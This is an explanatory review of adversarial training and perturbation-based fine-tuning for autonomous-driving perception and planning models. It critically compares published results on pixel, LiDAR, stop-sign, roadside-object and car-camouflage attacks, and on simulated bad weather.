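# Adversarial training and perturbation-based fine-tuning as defences for autonomous driving

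## What are these defences, and what do they defend?

Adversarial training and perturbation-based fine-tuning are two methods for making a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on deliberately disturbed inputs. In autonomous driving, the model may be a network that finds pedestrians in a camera image, a network that forecasts where the next car will go, or one large network that handles everything from camera input to steering. The disturbance, or perturbation, may be artificial fog added to a photograph. It may also be a pattern of pixel changes, too faint for a person to notice, that an algorithm has computed to make the network misread a stop sign.

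The methods differ in how they pick the disturbance. For each training example, adversarial training searches for the change that most increases the model's error, and it repeats the search as the model learns. Perturbation-based fine-tuning trains a working model a little further on copies of its data, degraded by effects chosen from a list, such as blur, glare, snow and sensor noise. Where the disturbance enters the driving system determines what either method can protect.

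### From sensor to steering

The older design is the modular stack. Engineers developed perception, prediction, planning and control as separate modules and optimised each independently, according to the benchmark paper *DriveAction* (2025). Perception turns camera images and LiDAR returns (laser range measurements) into a list of objects, and links each object's positions over time into a track. Prediction extends the tracks a few seconds into the future. Planning chooses a path through the forecast traffic, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake. Each module passes a short summary to the next, so an error in one module's output affects the modules after it. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the design's main weaknesses, because later stages amplify noise from perception.

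An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trainable network that maps sensor input to a planned path, or directly to steering and speed. Some of these networks have no separate modules. DAVE-2, a small one that researchers still use in simulator studies, maps a road image to driving commands. Others keep the chain's stages as modules inside the network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, write such a model as nested functions, with perception modules feeding prediction modules and a planning module on the outside. In UniAD, one of the two models they study, perception consists of tracking and mapping, and prediction consists of forecasting how other road users will move and which patches of ground they will occupy. The modules are connected by features, which are long vectors of numbers with no fixed human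 meaning. Because the whole network is trained together, training can use an error in the final path to adjust the layers that process the camera images.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) adds text. Hu and colleagues summarise it as a = H(F(x)). The input x consists of images from perhaps six to eight cameras, LiDAR points, a written instruction such as a turn at the next junction, and the car's speed and steering angle. F is a large vision-language model. According to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), its vision encoder converts the images into an internal representation, which its language model combines with the instruction. H is the head that produces the action, which can be a series of future positions (waypoints), a profile of speed and curvature, direct control commands, or text that other software parses. In some designs the language model only provides guidance,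 and a faster planner produces the path. Recent models instead link written reasoning closely to the path. Examples listed in *ExploreVLA* (2026) include AutoVLA, which produces both in a single sequence, and Alpamayo-R1, which connects its path to a written chain of causes.

A perturbation can enter these systems at five places.

| Where it enters | What changes | Designs with this entry point |
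|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Pixels or laser points | All |
| Internal features | Numbers passing between layers or modules | End-to-end models, VLAs, and the networks inside a modular stack |
| Object tracks | The position histories from which the system forecasts | Modular stacks, and end-to-end models with a tracking module |
| Other vehicles' behaviour | The traffic itself | All |
| Text | The instruction or the written reasoning | VLAs, and other designs that take language input |

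The rows overlap somewhat. An attacker can perturb a track either by fooling the tracker or by driving a slightly unusual path. In the second case, the track is accurate and the perturbation is in the attacker's driving.

### Who causes the disturbance, and what limits it

An attacker, or a training algorithm standing in for one, chooses an adversarial perturbation within a limit called the perturbation budget, written ε. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, define the permitted inputs as a ball of radius ε around the original. Under the most common measure of distance, the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms instead limit the total change, using the root of the summed squares and the sum of absolute changes respectively. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness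 levels per colour channel, so a common budget of 8/255 allows a shift of about 3 per cent of the range.

The budget is meant to keep the right answer the same. Without it the test would be meaningless, because anyone who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn the whole picture a uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. A sticker on a road sign can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so its area is limited instead.

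Common corruptions are caused by weather, lenses, compression and electronics, and are not aimed at the model. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) catalogued 38 types of image perturbation from the literature in eight groups, including noise, blur, weather and colour shifts. Some of them do not resemble anything a car would meet. They judged by eye the strongest level of each effect at which they could still understand the scene, set that as the maximum, and divided the range into five steps. They also excluded transformations such as large rotations and mirror images, because an upside-down road has no correct steering command to learn. Heavy fog within these limits may change most pixels by far more than 8/255, but unlike the smaller adversarial perturbation, it is not optimised against the model.

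A behaviour-level adversary is another road user, usually simulated, whose movements a researcher or an algorithm chooses to make the driving model fail. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate this from the other two. Reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, uses an observation function (what the agent perceives in a given situation) and a transition function (which situation follows from its action). Fog and pixel noise disturb the observation, while a van that brakes without warning changes the transition. The car may perceive the van perfectly and still crash because it misjudged what the driver would do. The natural limits on such an adversary are vehicle physics and some standard of plausible driving, which is much harder to specify than the pixel budget ε. Without that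 standard, the adversary could ram the car at full speed, which would defeat any planner and give it nothing to learn from.

### Searching for the worst case

Adversarial training has a compact mathematical statement, which Mądry and colleagues made standard. Let θ be the model's parameters, x an input, y the right answer, δ the perturbation, and L the loss, a number that grows with the model's error. The aim is

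min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of perturbations that the budget allows and E is the average over the training data. The inner step holds the model fixed and looks for the permitted δ with the highest loss, which is simply an attack on the current model. The outer step holds δ fixed and adjusts θ to bring that loss down. Training alternates the two, so each round of attacks targets the model as it now stands.

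The alternation is not obviously sound, because δ was the worst case only for the old parameters. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies it for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the inner maximum is a descent direction for the whole objective. Neural networks break the theorem's assumptions, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, and real attacks find the maximum only approximately. The case for the procedure is therefore mostly experimental. They found that the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training.

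The cheapest inner step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every pixel the full distance ε in that direction, all in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

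xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

If a pixel has changed by more than the budget allows, the projection Π reduces the change to the maximum allowed. PGD normally starts from a random point inside the permitted set. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. These settings became a convention.

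PGD's extra steps make a large difference. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an even mixture of clean and FGSM-perturbed images, and its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. However, they tested it against the same one-step method. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget and attacked them with PGD, they found no robustness, because the networks had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that a single step produces. With small budgets, the two methods find similar perturbations, so training on FGSM examples does less harm. PGD can also miss the true maximum of the loss, but when Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images, the final loss values clustered closely. From this they conjectured, but did not prove, that no other gradient-based attack would do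 much better.

Computing gradients requires access to the model, which the attacker has in a white-box attack but not in a black-box one. Yan and Yin classify black-box attacks by what the attacker uses instead: a substitute model on which to prepare the attack before transferring it, the target's confidence scores, or only its final decisions. The CIFAR-10 network just described classified 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly, but only 64.2 per cent under PGD perturbations transferred from an independently trained copy and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step white-box attack. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can be an even stricter test. For driving models, Zhang and colleagues let the white-box attacker inject noise between the modules as well as into the images, and limit the black-box attacker to the images. An intruder who can rewrite the signals inside a car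 could presumably send steering commands directly, so noise between the modules makes more sense as a training device than as an example of a likely attack.

### Sampling from a list

Perturbation-based fine-tuning drops the inner maximum. Its objective is an ordinary average over a catalogue C of corruptions c:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, c(x), y) ], with c drawn from C

Lambertenghi and colleagues took a network already trained in clear weather to label every pixel of a road scene, and trained it for one more epoch (one pass through the data) on new images with their perturbation types applied at full strength. For lane keeping, they needed correct driving commands as well as images. They let DAVE-2 drive new simulated roads with its camera input perturbed at all five intensities, while a conventional controller that knew the true road position recorded what the right steering and throttle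 would have been. They then trained DAVE-2 on those recordings for one epoch. They call this "adversarial retraining", although no step in it searches for a worst case.

Adversarial training can also start from a trained model, so the word "fine-tuning" doesn't distinguish the two defences. Zhang and colleagues started from one because one epoch of adversarial training on UniAD took a full day. Their method is still adversarial training because it recomputes the worst perturbation against the model as it changes.

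A control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows how much the search contributes. They trained the digit classifier on random noise of the same maximum size as the FGSM perturbations. Its error on FGSM examples was 86.2 per cent with one type of noise and 90.4 per cent with another, against 89.4 per cent with no defence. Random noise points in no particular direction, so on average it hardly moves the model's output and gives training little to correct. Sampling is still useful for conditions such as fog. If the car will meet fog, samples of fog are the relevant practice, because no weather produces a faint optimised pixel pattern.

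### A detector with 10,000 pixels

A simple detector shows why tiny changes to an image can greatly affect the output and how adversarial training counters this. The detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a pedestrian when the total is above zero. For one image, the total is +2.

An attacker may change each pixel by 8/255, or about 0.0314 on a scale from 0 to 1. They darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0314 × 0.01, but the 10,000 changes together lower it by 3.14, to −1.14, and the pedestrian goes undetected. If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have shifted by about 0.03, a hundredth as much.

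Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule: the score moves by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. That product equals ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, here 100. For a detector this simple FGSM finds the exact worst case, and one can write the inner maximum straight into the loss. For an image that does contain a pedestrian, with score s, the loss becomes

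log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − s))

The loss is 0.13 on the clean image, without the ε term, and 1.42 under attack. Training can reduce the loss under attack by raising s or by shrinking ‖w‖₁, but these aims conflict at each pixel. Each unit of weight on a pixel adds that pixel's evidence to the score and lets the attack subtract ε. Training therefore increases the weight on pixels whose evidence exceeds ε, here 0.0314, and shrinks the other weights towards zero.

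Suppose 400 pixels along the pedestrian's outline carry evidence of 0.1 each, and the other 9,600 carry about 0.017 each. With equal weights of 0.01, they add up to the original score of 2, most of it from the 9,600 fainter pixels. Adversarial training removes the weight from those pixels and raises it on the 400. When the 400 weights reach 0.05, the clean score is again 2, but the sum of absolute weights has fallen from 100 to 20. The same attack now removes only 0.63, and the detector still reports the pedestrian with a score of 1.37. The fainter pixels held real information, and losing it is one way robustness can reduce clean performance.

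*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) compares the adversarial objective with the lasso, a standard statistical technique that adds a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, and finds the two remarkably similar. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) explains the similarity through dual norms. The sum of absolute weights is the dual of the norm that limits the change to each pixel, so it measures the most that a perturbation within that limit can move the output. Goodfellow and colleagues note, however, that in adversarial logistic regression the penalty sits inside the loss, so it can fade once the model classifies with a wide enough margin, while the lasso penalty always applies.

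Deep networks are not linear, so the example is only a rough guide to how they behave. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear around an input for the same arithmetic to explain their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by counting the linear pieces a network passes through between an image and its attacked version. It found many, and more along FGSM directions than along random ones. Small aligned changes adding up probably still explain much of the weakness, but the best direction changes as the image is altered, which is why PGD recomputes it at each step.

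### Measures, and two ways of testing

Object detectors are usually scored by average precision. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. (Some three-dimensional benchmarks use the distance between the boxes' centres instead.) Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall as the confidence required to report an object is lowered. Its mean over object classes is called mAP. Networks that label every pixel are scored by overlap alone.

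The common measure for planned paths is path error, the distance in metres between where the model plans to be and where the human driver in the recording went, usually over the next three seconds. Figures from different papers are often not comparable. Hu and colleagues list UniAD with an average error of 0.69 metres on nuScenes, a standard set of recorded city driving, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 1.08 metres for the undefended model on the same dataset. A likely cause is that some papers average the error over all moments up to each second, while others take it only at that second. Path error also counts a path that differs from the human driver's as a mistake, even if it is equally safe. Papers usually also report collision rate, which is the share of planned paths that would hit a recorded road user or, in a simulator, the share of drives with a crash.

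Path error is used in open-loop evaluation, which scores a model's outputs on recorded data without letting it drive. In closed-loop evaluation, the model controls a simulated car, and its actions change what the cameras show next. A small steering error may then correct itself, or it may grow as it takes the car to a part of the road that no training image covered. Closed-loop evaluation uses different measures. Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. In the traditional definition from CARLA, a widely used open simulator, driving score is route completion multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each collision, red-light violation or other infraction. A car that finishes 90 per cent of its route with a factor of 0.6 scores 54. Success rate is the share of drives that reach the goal.

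Closed-loop figures are more relevant than open-loop ones, and Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several earlier findings that open-loop tests miss failures of the whole system. But closed-loop figures are sensitive to the simulator. In the same study, DAVE-2 was trained separately for two simulators and completed every undisturbed drive in both. With artificial snow on the camera image, it reached the goal in 30 per cent of drives in one simulator and 96 per cent in the other.

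The distinction between open-loop and closed-loop tests is also less clear than the names suggest. Hu and colleagues describe NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, as a closed-loop simulation environment, but label the table of its results "open-loop planning". NAVSIM simulates a planned path for a few seconds while the surrounding traffic follows its recorded movements, without reacting. If the planned path relies on another driver letting the car in, the score cannot show whether that driver would have done so.

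## How well does adversarial training protect detection of objects and signs?

The classifiers that Mądry and colleagues trained gave one label per image, so an attack had only one error to maximise. A detector outputs a class, a confidence score and a box for each car, pedestrian or cyclist it detects, and in three-dimensional detection the box has a position, a size and a heading. An attack can make the detector miss a pedestrian, label the pedestrian as a car, place a car ten metres too far away, or report a car on an empty road. Training against one of these errors may give no protection against the others.

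### Many objects and several losses

Before running PGD against a detector, a researcher has to decide what counts as the error. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, worked through this for detectors that use only cameras. They matched each predicted object to a true one when the two centres lay close together on the ground, and averaged the attack's loss over the objects in the image. One version of the attack maximised the classification error. Another maximised the localisation error:

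L_loc = (1/N) Σᵢ ( ‖p̂ᵢ − pᵢ‖₁ + ‖ĥᵢ − hᵢ‖₁ + ‖v̂ᵢ − vᵢ‖₁ )

Here N is the number of objects, p, h and v are an object's true position, heading and velocity, and the hats mark the detector's estimates on the perturbed image. Each pixel's gradient is now a sum of contributions from many objects, which can point in opposite directions. A perturbation that causes a high average loss may shift the predicted boxes of several large cars but leave a distant cyclist's box intact.

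Whether an attack on class or on position does more damage depends on the detector's design. FCOS3D detects objects in one camera image at a time, while BEVDet merges the views from six cameras into a single map seen from above. Without any attack, both have an mAP a little over 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Under pixel attacks of 1 to 50 steps, FCOS3D averaged 0.086 when the attack targeted class and 0.052 when it targeted position. BEVDet averaged 0.056 against the class attack and 0.106 against the position attack. Adversarial training that searched only for class errors would therefore miss the more damaging attack on FCOS3D, and training that searched only for position errors would miss the more damaging one on BEVDet. The class and position losses can be added together, but one is based on probabilities and the other on metres of displacement, so the larger term dominates the search.

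### Estimating depth from cameras

A camera image shows an object's direction but not its distance, so BEVDet estimates a depth for every pixel. It uses these depths to place the image's features on an overhead map, called the bird's-eye view, and then detects objects on that map. If a perturbation changes the depth estimates, the features end up in the wrong place.

BEVDepth is nearly the same detector as BEVDet, except that its developers trained the depth estimate directly against LiDAR measurements. Xie and colleagues compared the two using NDS, the nuScenes benchmark's overall score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. Averaged over their white-box attacks, BEVDet scored 0.107 and BEVDepth 0.149, about 40 per cent more. Among single-camera detectors, a successor to FCOS3D with better depth estimates was also slightly more robust. These gains came from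 more accurate depth on clean images, without adversarial training. A depth-aware form of adversarial training for a single camera would add the depth error to the loss used to search for perturbations, so that the detector trained on those that most distort its depth estimates. The comparison makes this a reasonable idea but is only indirect evidence for it. Better depth estimates are also not the only way to improve robustness. DETR3D, which makes no explicit depth estimate, scored 0.176, and 0.195 when its training data gave more weight to rare classes.

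These scores are all low. The same detectors score roughly 0.4 on clean images, but the size of the drop is approximate because Xie and colleagues measured clean performance on the full validation set and attacked performance on a much smaller one. Detectors with better clean scores were not reliably more robust.

Earlier video frames helped only when they were clean. When Xie and colleagues attacked just the current frame, a version of BEVDepth that also uses a previous frame scored 0.214, against 0.149 for the single-frame version. They also attacked every frame given to BEVFormer, which carries its overhead map forward in time. It scored 0.145 with this memory and 0.159 without it, because the errors had entered the memory too. A physical attack on the street would resemble this second case, since it would appear in every frame.

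### Moving laser points

An attack budget for LiDAR limits how far points move and how many are added or deleted, because a scan has no pixel brightness to limit. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, defined three attacks. Point perturbation moves each point by at most ε, which they set as high as 10 cm. Point detachment deletes up to 2 per cent of the points, choosing those with the largest gradients. Point attachment copies the most influential points and shifts the copies, adding 164 points per scan on the KITTI dataset. Real sensors produce untargeted versions of all three effects through range errors, dark surfaces that return no pulse, and interference from other cars' lasers.

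Many LiDAR detectors divide space into small cells called voxels and average the points in each, which makes the worst-case perturbation harder to find. Points in the same voxel receive the same gradient, so they move together. The gradient also doesn't reflect what happens when a point moves into a different voxel. On SECOND, a voxel-based detector, a PGD attack of 7 cm raised mAP to 103 per cent of its clean value. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan reversed the direction of every movement, the attack began to work, and at 10 cm SECOND kept 71 per cent of its clean score. Movements computed on a different network, one that labels each point in a scan, cut that to 48 per cent. Because this attack did more harm than those using SECOND's own gradients, SECOND's white-box score probably overstates its robustness.

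They also tried simple transformations of the input. Rotating the scan before detection raised PointPillar, another detector, from 7 to 60 per cent of its clean score, but an attacker who allowed for the rotation brought it back to 8 per cent. That left adversarial training, which tended to lower accuracy on clean scans. To limit this cost, they proposed balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT). It computes one loss on clean scans and another on attacked ones, and gives more weight to whichever is currently harder:

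p_clean, p_adv = softmax(−L_clean, −L_adv)

u = −(1 − p)^γ · log p + ζ, computed separately for clean and attacked scans

L_total = (u_clean · L_clean + u_adv · L_adv) / (u_clean + u_adv)

with γ = 2 and ζ = 0.5. Suppose the clean loss is 1 and the attacked loss is 2. The softmax gives p values of 0.73 and 0.27, which lead to u values of 0.52 and 1.20, so the clean scans receive 30 per cent of the weight and the attacked scans 70 per cent. Without ζ, the clean scans would receive only 3 per cent and would almost drop out of training.

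The table gives mAP out of 100 for five of the eight detectors, on clean scans and under 10 cm point perturbation.

| Detector | Clean: undefended | Clean: adversarial training | Clean: BAFT | Attacked: undefended | Attacked: adversarial training | Attacked: BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.6 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 49.3 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| PDV | 75.9 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 87.6 | 76.6 |
| PointPillar | 67.2 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 4.9 | 47.2 | 44.9 |
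| 3DSSD | 71.5 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 13.6 | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| PointRCNN | 72.6 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 10.5 | 38.4 | 35.2 |

As its designers intended, BAFT avoided the average drop in accuracy on clean scans that came with adversarial training. Across all eight detectors, average clean mAP was 72.1 with normal training, 70.2 with adversarial training and 72.4 with BAFT.

The scores under attack are harder to trust. After adversarial training, SECOND and PDV found objects far better in attacked scans than in clean ones, which a true worst-case attack could not cause. This probably happened because the attack uses the true boxes to compute how to move points, so the displaced points contain information about where the objects are. Zhang, Hou and Yuan trained on single-step attacks to save time, which would make this pattern regular and easy to learn. Three of the eight detectors scored higher under attack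 than on clean scans after adversarial training, and four did after BAFT. All of them are voxel-based detectors, whose gradients were unreliable to begin with.

The figures for 3DSSD and PointRCNN, which process the point cloud directly, are more believable. Adversarial training raised PointRCNN's score under attack from 10.5 to 38.4 and lowered its score on clean scans by less than two points. This is a substantial gain, but the detector's score under attack is still little more than half its clean score. BAFT protected these two detectors slightly less well than ordinary adversarial training did.

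Adversarial training against the attachment attack, which adds points, made PointRCNN perform worse. Its score under that attack fell from 56.8 to 30.4, and its score on clean scans fell from 72.6 to 36.9. With BAFT it scored 54.5 under attack and 63.1 on clean scans, which was better than with adversarial training but still worse than with no defence.

### Stop signs and the car in front

The camera and LiDAR studies of 2022 and 2023 mostly tested research detectors on digitally altered data. Later work moved towards production software and objects that someone could leave on a street. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma.ai. Its network, Supercombo, estimates the distance to the car in front from camera images. This is a regression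 task, with error measured in metres.

Their attacks changed only the image region that the car in front occupies, and they measured how far the distance estimate moved from its value on the clean frame. For cars within 20 metres, random noise moved it by 0.3 metres on average, FGSM by 18.3 and Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its own step size, by 34.5. Beyond 20 metres, the Auto-PGD error was about 8 metres. Such an error is most dangerous at close range. If a car 15 metres ahead appears to be almost 50 metres ahead, braking would seem unnecessary.

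Chen and colleagues then retrained the network on 9,600 attacked frames and tested it on attacks it had not been trained on. They also trained one version on an equal mixture of four attacks: random noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD and CAP-Attack, which updates a patch on the car in front from frame to frame. Training on the mixture reduced the close-range error under Auto-PGD from 34.5 to 5.8 metres, compared with 16.8 metres after training only on FGSM and 7.4 metres after training only on random noise.

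Random noise surprisingly protected better than FGSM, even though it did almost nothing for the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues. This may be due to how Chen and colleagues built their data. They describe adversarial training by its usual formula, with an inner maximum, but they trained on a set of attacked frames generated in advance. The test frames seem to have come from the same set. Perturbations optimised against the original network become less effective after any retraining changes its parameters, so part of the improvement may have little to do with robustness. A fresh attack on the retrained network would be a much stricter test.

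The network retrained on the mixture also did very badly on cars 60 to 80 metres away when only random noise was added. Its average error was −43 metres, compared with 0.14 metres for the undefended network. It judged the cars to be much closer than they were, which could make a vehicle brake for no reason. Chen and colleagues conclude that robustness at close range reduced accuracy at long range. Their other results for the same network and distance do not fit that explanation well, because the average errors under FGSM, Auto-PGD and CAP-Attack were all below 1.5 metres. These averages are signed, however, so large errors in opposite directions could cancel out. The −43 metres may reflect a real weakness or a fault in one test, and the test would have to be repeated to find out which.

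For road signs, they trained YOLOv8, a widely used image detector, to find stop signs. One of the attacks was RP2, which perturbs only the surface of the sign and is optimised to work from different distances and angles, as a sticker would have to. A detector retrained on RP2 examples reached an mAP of 40.8 per cent on FGSM images, compared with 72.7 for the undefended detector. With random noise, it scored 55.1, against 70.5 for the undefended detector. The two detectors may not have been tested on identical images, but the drops are large and suggest that retraining had fitted the detector to RP2's patterns and made it worse at handling other perturbations.

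Training on a mixture gave less one-sided results, raising the score to 88.6 under FGSM and 90.6 under noise but lowering it from 95.1 to 87.9 under Auto-PGD and from 89.0 to 82.0 under RP2. On signs, Auto-PGD hardly harmed the undefended detector, while random noise did serious damage. This is odd because an optimised perturbation should do at least as much harm as random noise of the same size, so either the perturbation budgets differed or the search failed on this detector. The comparison for adversarial training also has no scores on clean signs.

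Adversarial training has the clear practical advantage of adding no computation while the car is driving. Chen and colleagues achieved a similar close-range error, 5.0 metres under Auto-PGD, by using a generative image model to repair each frame before it reached Supercombo. The repair took one to two seconds per frame, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 to 56 metres.

### A roadside cylinder and a painted car

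Two recent tests used attacks that take the form of objects in the scene. In *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), the attack is a cylinder about two metres high that stands beside a vehicle without touching it. The attack adjusts the cylinder's surface pattern and, slightly, its shape, so that detectors miss or misplace nearby vehicles. A single design has to work in every scene. Li and colleagues rendered the cylinder into recorded nuScenes images with the correct perspective for each camera, and with nearer objects blocking it where they should. They first inserted a plain grey cylinder with the shape the attack starts from, to measure how much accuracy BEVDet loses merely because something is in the way. BEVDet's mAP was 0.309 on the original scenes, 0.275 with the grey cylinder and 0.160 with the adversarial one.

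The features that had helped against pixel attacks in 2023 helped little here. GeoBEV, a camera detector that learned depth from LiDAR data, scored 0.391 with the grey cylinder but 0.226 with the adversarial one, a loss of 42 per cent. BEVDet lost the same percentage, although the two detectors differ in more than their depth training. A version of BEVDet that also uses an earlier frame lost 36 per cent. The cylinder also appears in the earlier frame, so neither frame gives the detector a clean view.

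To test this defence, Li and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of BEVDet's training data with PGD examples (budget 8/255, 20 steps) and fine-tuned it for two epochs. The fine-tuned detector scored 0.251 with the grey cylinder and 0.176 with the adversarial one, a drop of 30 per cent, compared with 42 per cent without the defence. Training on faint pixel noise therefore gave some protection against a solid object, but the absolute benefit was very small. The fine-tuned detector scored 0.017 higher than the undefended one beside the adversarial cylinder, but 0.025 lower on ordinary scenes.

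Even that result probably overstates the protection, because Li and colleagues had optimised the cylinder against the undefended BEVDet, and an attack can be much weaker against a model it was not designed for. In their transfer tests, which used a simpler set-up where nothing could hide the cylinder, one designed against BEVDet reduced the mAP of a different detector, BEVFormer, by 17 per cent, while one designed against BEVFormer itself reduced it by 51 per cent. The gap would presumably be smaller for a fine-tuned BEVDet, which has the same architecture as the original. There is also no score for the fine-tuned detector against PGD, so it is impossible to know whether two epochs were enough to protect it even against pixel perturbations.

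In October 2026, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues reported a far better result for fine-tuning in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*. They designed a camouflage pattern that covers a whole car. Their method compares the detector's overhead map with and without the car, and adjusts the pattern until the map around the car's position resembles that of an empty road. They limited the comparison to that area because the car affects only about 3 per cent of the map, and the attack had almost no effect when they optimised over all of it. In the CARLA simulator, the camouflage reduced the average precision of BEVFormer-base, the larger version of BEVFormer, from 0.618 to 0.191. When they printed the pattern and stuck it onto a real Audi, BEVFormer-base missed the car in about half of the cases in which it had detected the car in normal paint.

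They then fine-tuned the detectors on 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car. BEVFormer-base recovered to 0.615 under attack, almost exactly its unattacked score.

| | Li and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | BEVDet | BEVFormer-base |
| Scenes | Recorded (nuScenes) | Simulated (CARLA) |
| Fine-tuned on | PGD pixel perturbations | The camouflage |
| Tested on | Adversarial cylinder | The same camouflage |
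| Undefended, no attack | 0.275 (grey cylinder) | 0.618 |
| Undefended, attacked | 0.160 | 0.191 |
| Fine-tuned, attacked | 0.176 | 0.615 |
| Fine-tuned, no attack | 0.251 (grey cylinder) | No figure |

The two studies suggest that fine-tuning can almost cancel a perturbation that the detector has trained on but does little against a different one. The stop-sign detector that trained on RP2 and then failed on FGSM fits this pattern. However, the two studies are not a controlled comparison, because they used different detectors, scenes and amounts of adversarial data. Their scores also differ, since Li and colleagues average over all object classes and Lyu and colleagues score only cars. A proper test would fine-tune one detector on one of the perturbations and measure it against both perturbations.

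Lyu and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned detectors on unseen camouflage. The training and test data used different camera configurations but the same pattern and model of car, so the detector may have learned only that this pattern belongs to a car. They had five camouflage patterns by other researchers, but these would have been an easy test because none had lowered the undefended BEVFormer-base's score below 0.559. A new pattern optimised against the fine-tuned detector would be much more informative.

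The recovery may also come from practice with simulated scenes. These detectors had learned from real images and initially did poorly in the simulator, where BEVFormer-base scored only 0.309 on the car in normal paint. One epoch on 500 ordinary simulated samples doubled its score to 0.618. The 500 camouflaged samples gave the detectors practice with both simulated scenes and the camouflage, and there was no control group fine-tuned on normally painted cars to separate the two effects. Lift-Splat-Shoot, a network that marks the area vehicles occupy on the overhead map, scored 0.614 on camouflaged cars after fine-tuning. That is well above the 0.509 it had scored on cars in normal paint before fine-tuning, which suggests that practice with simulated scenes mattered.

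BEVFormer-base was also among the best cases. The small version of BEVFormer fell from 0.721 to 0.285 under attack and recovered only to 0.479, while the tiny version fell from 0.514 to 0.381 and recovered to 0.416. Lyu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The smaller networks may lack the capacity to learn the camouflage alongside everything else, but two other fairly small networks recovered well, so size alone cannot explain it.

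Fine-tuning of this kind could still be a useful repair once someone has found a particular pattern on the road, because 500 simulated samples are easy to produce. But Lyu and colleagues needed only about 20 hours on one graphics processor to optimise their camouflage, and an attacker with access to the repaired detector, or to a similar one, could repeat the process to make a new pattern.

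## Does fine-tuning on degraded images help a car drive in bad conditions?

An attacker can switch to a new camouflage pattern once a detector has been trained to overcome the old one, but rain and low sun do not change in response to a car's training. A defence that works only against familiar disturbances could therefore still be useful in bad conditions. Nobody can collect images of every kind of bad weather in advance, so researchers usually imitate it with simple image filters. Fine-tuning on the filtered images helps only if the improvement carries over to real weather.

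### Building the training set

The researcher first chooses which disturbances to apply and a scale of strengths, then produces the disturbed images and determines the correct output for each one. After deciding how many clean images to include, the researcher fine-tunes the model on the combined set and tests it in conditions absent from the training data.

Two driving studies, one in a simulator and one on a street, took their camera disturbances from PerturbationDrive, an open-source library. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes three kinds of disturbance. Static effects alter each frame separately. Dynamic effects, such as smoke or drops of water sliding down the lens, move smoothly from one frame to the next. Attention-guided effects disturb only the pixels the network relies on most, such as those showing lane markings or vehicles. These fall between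 sampling from a list and an adversarial search, because the model's internals determine where the disturbance goes but nothing optimises the disturbance itself.

Three people set the maximum strength of each static effect by eye and had to agree on it. The scale therefore reflects human eyesight, and effects that are equally hard for a person may differ greatly in difficulty for a network. In the 2025 simulator study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, zigzag lines drawn across the image never made DAVE-2 fail, whereas false colours made it fail in 76 per cent of drives. The snow filter made DAVE-2 fail in most drives, but it lowered the overlap score of SegFormer, the network that labels every pixel of a road scene, only from 0.66 to 0.64. Fine-tuning on the same set of effects may therefore help one model but do little for another.

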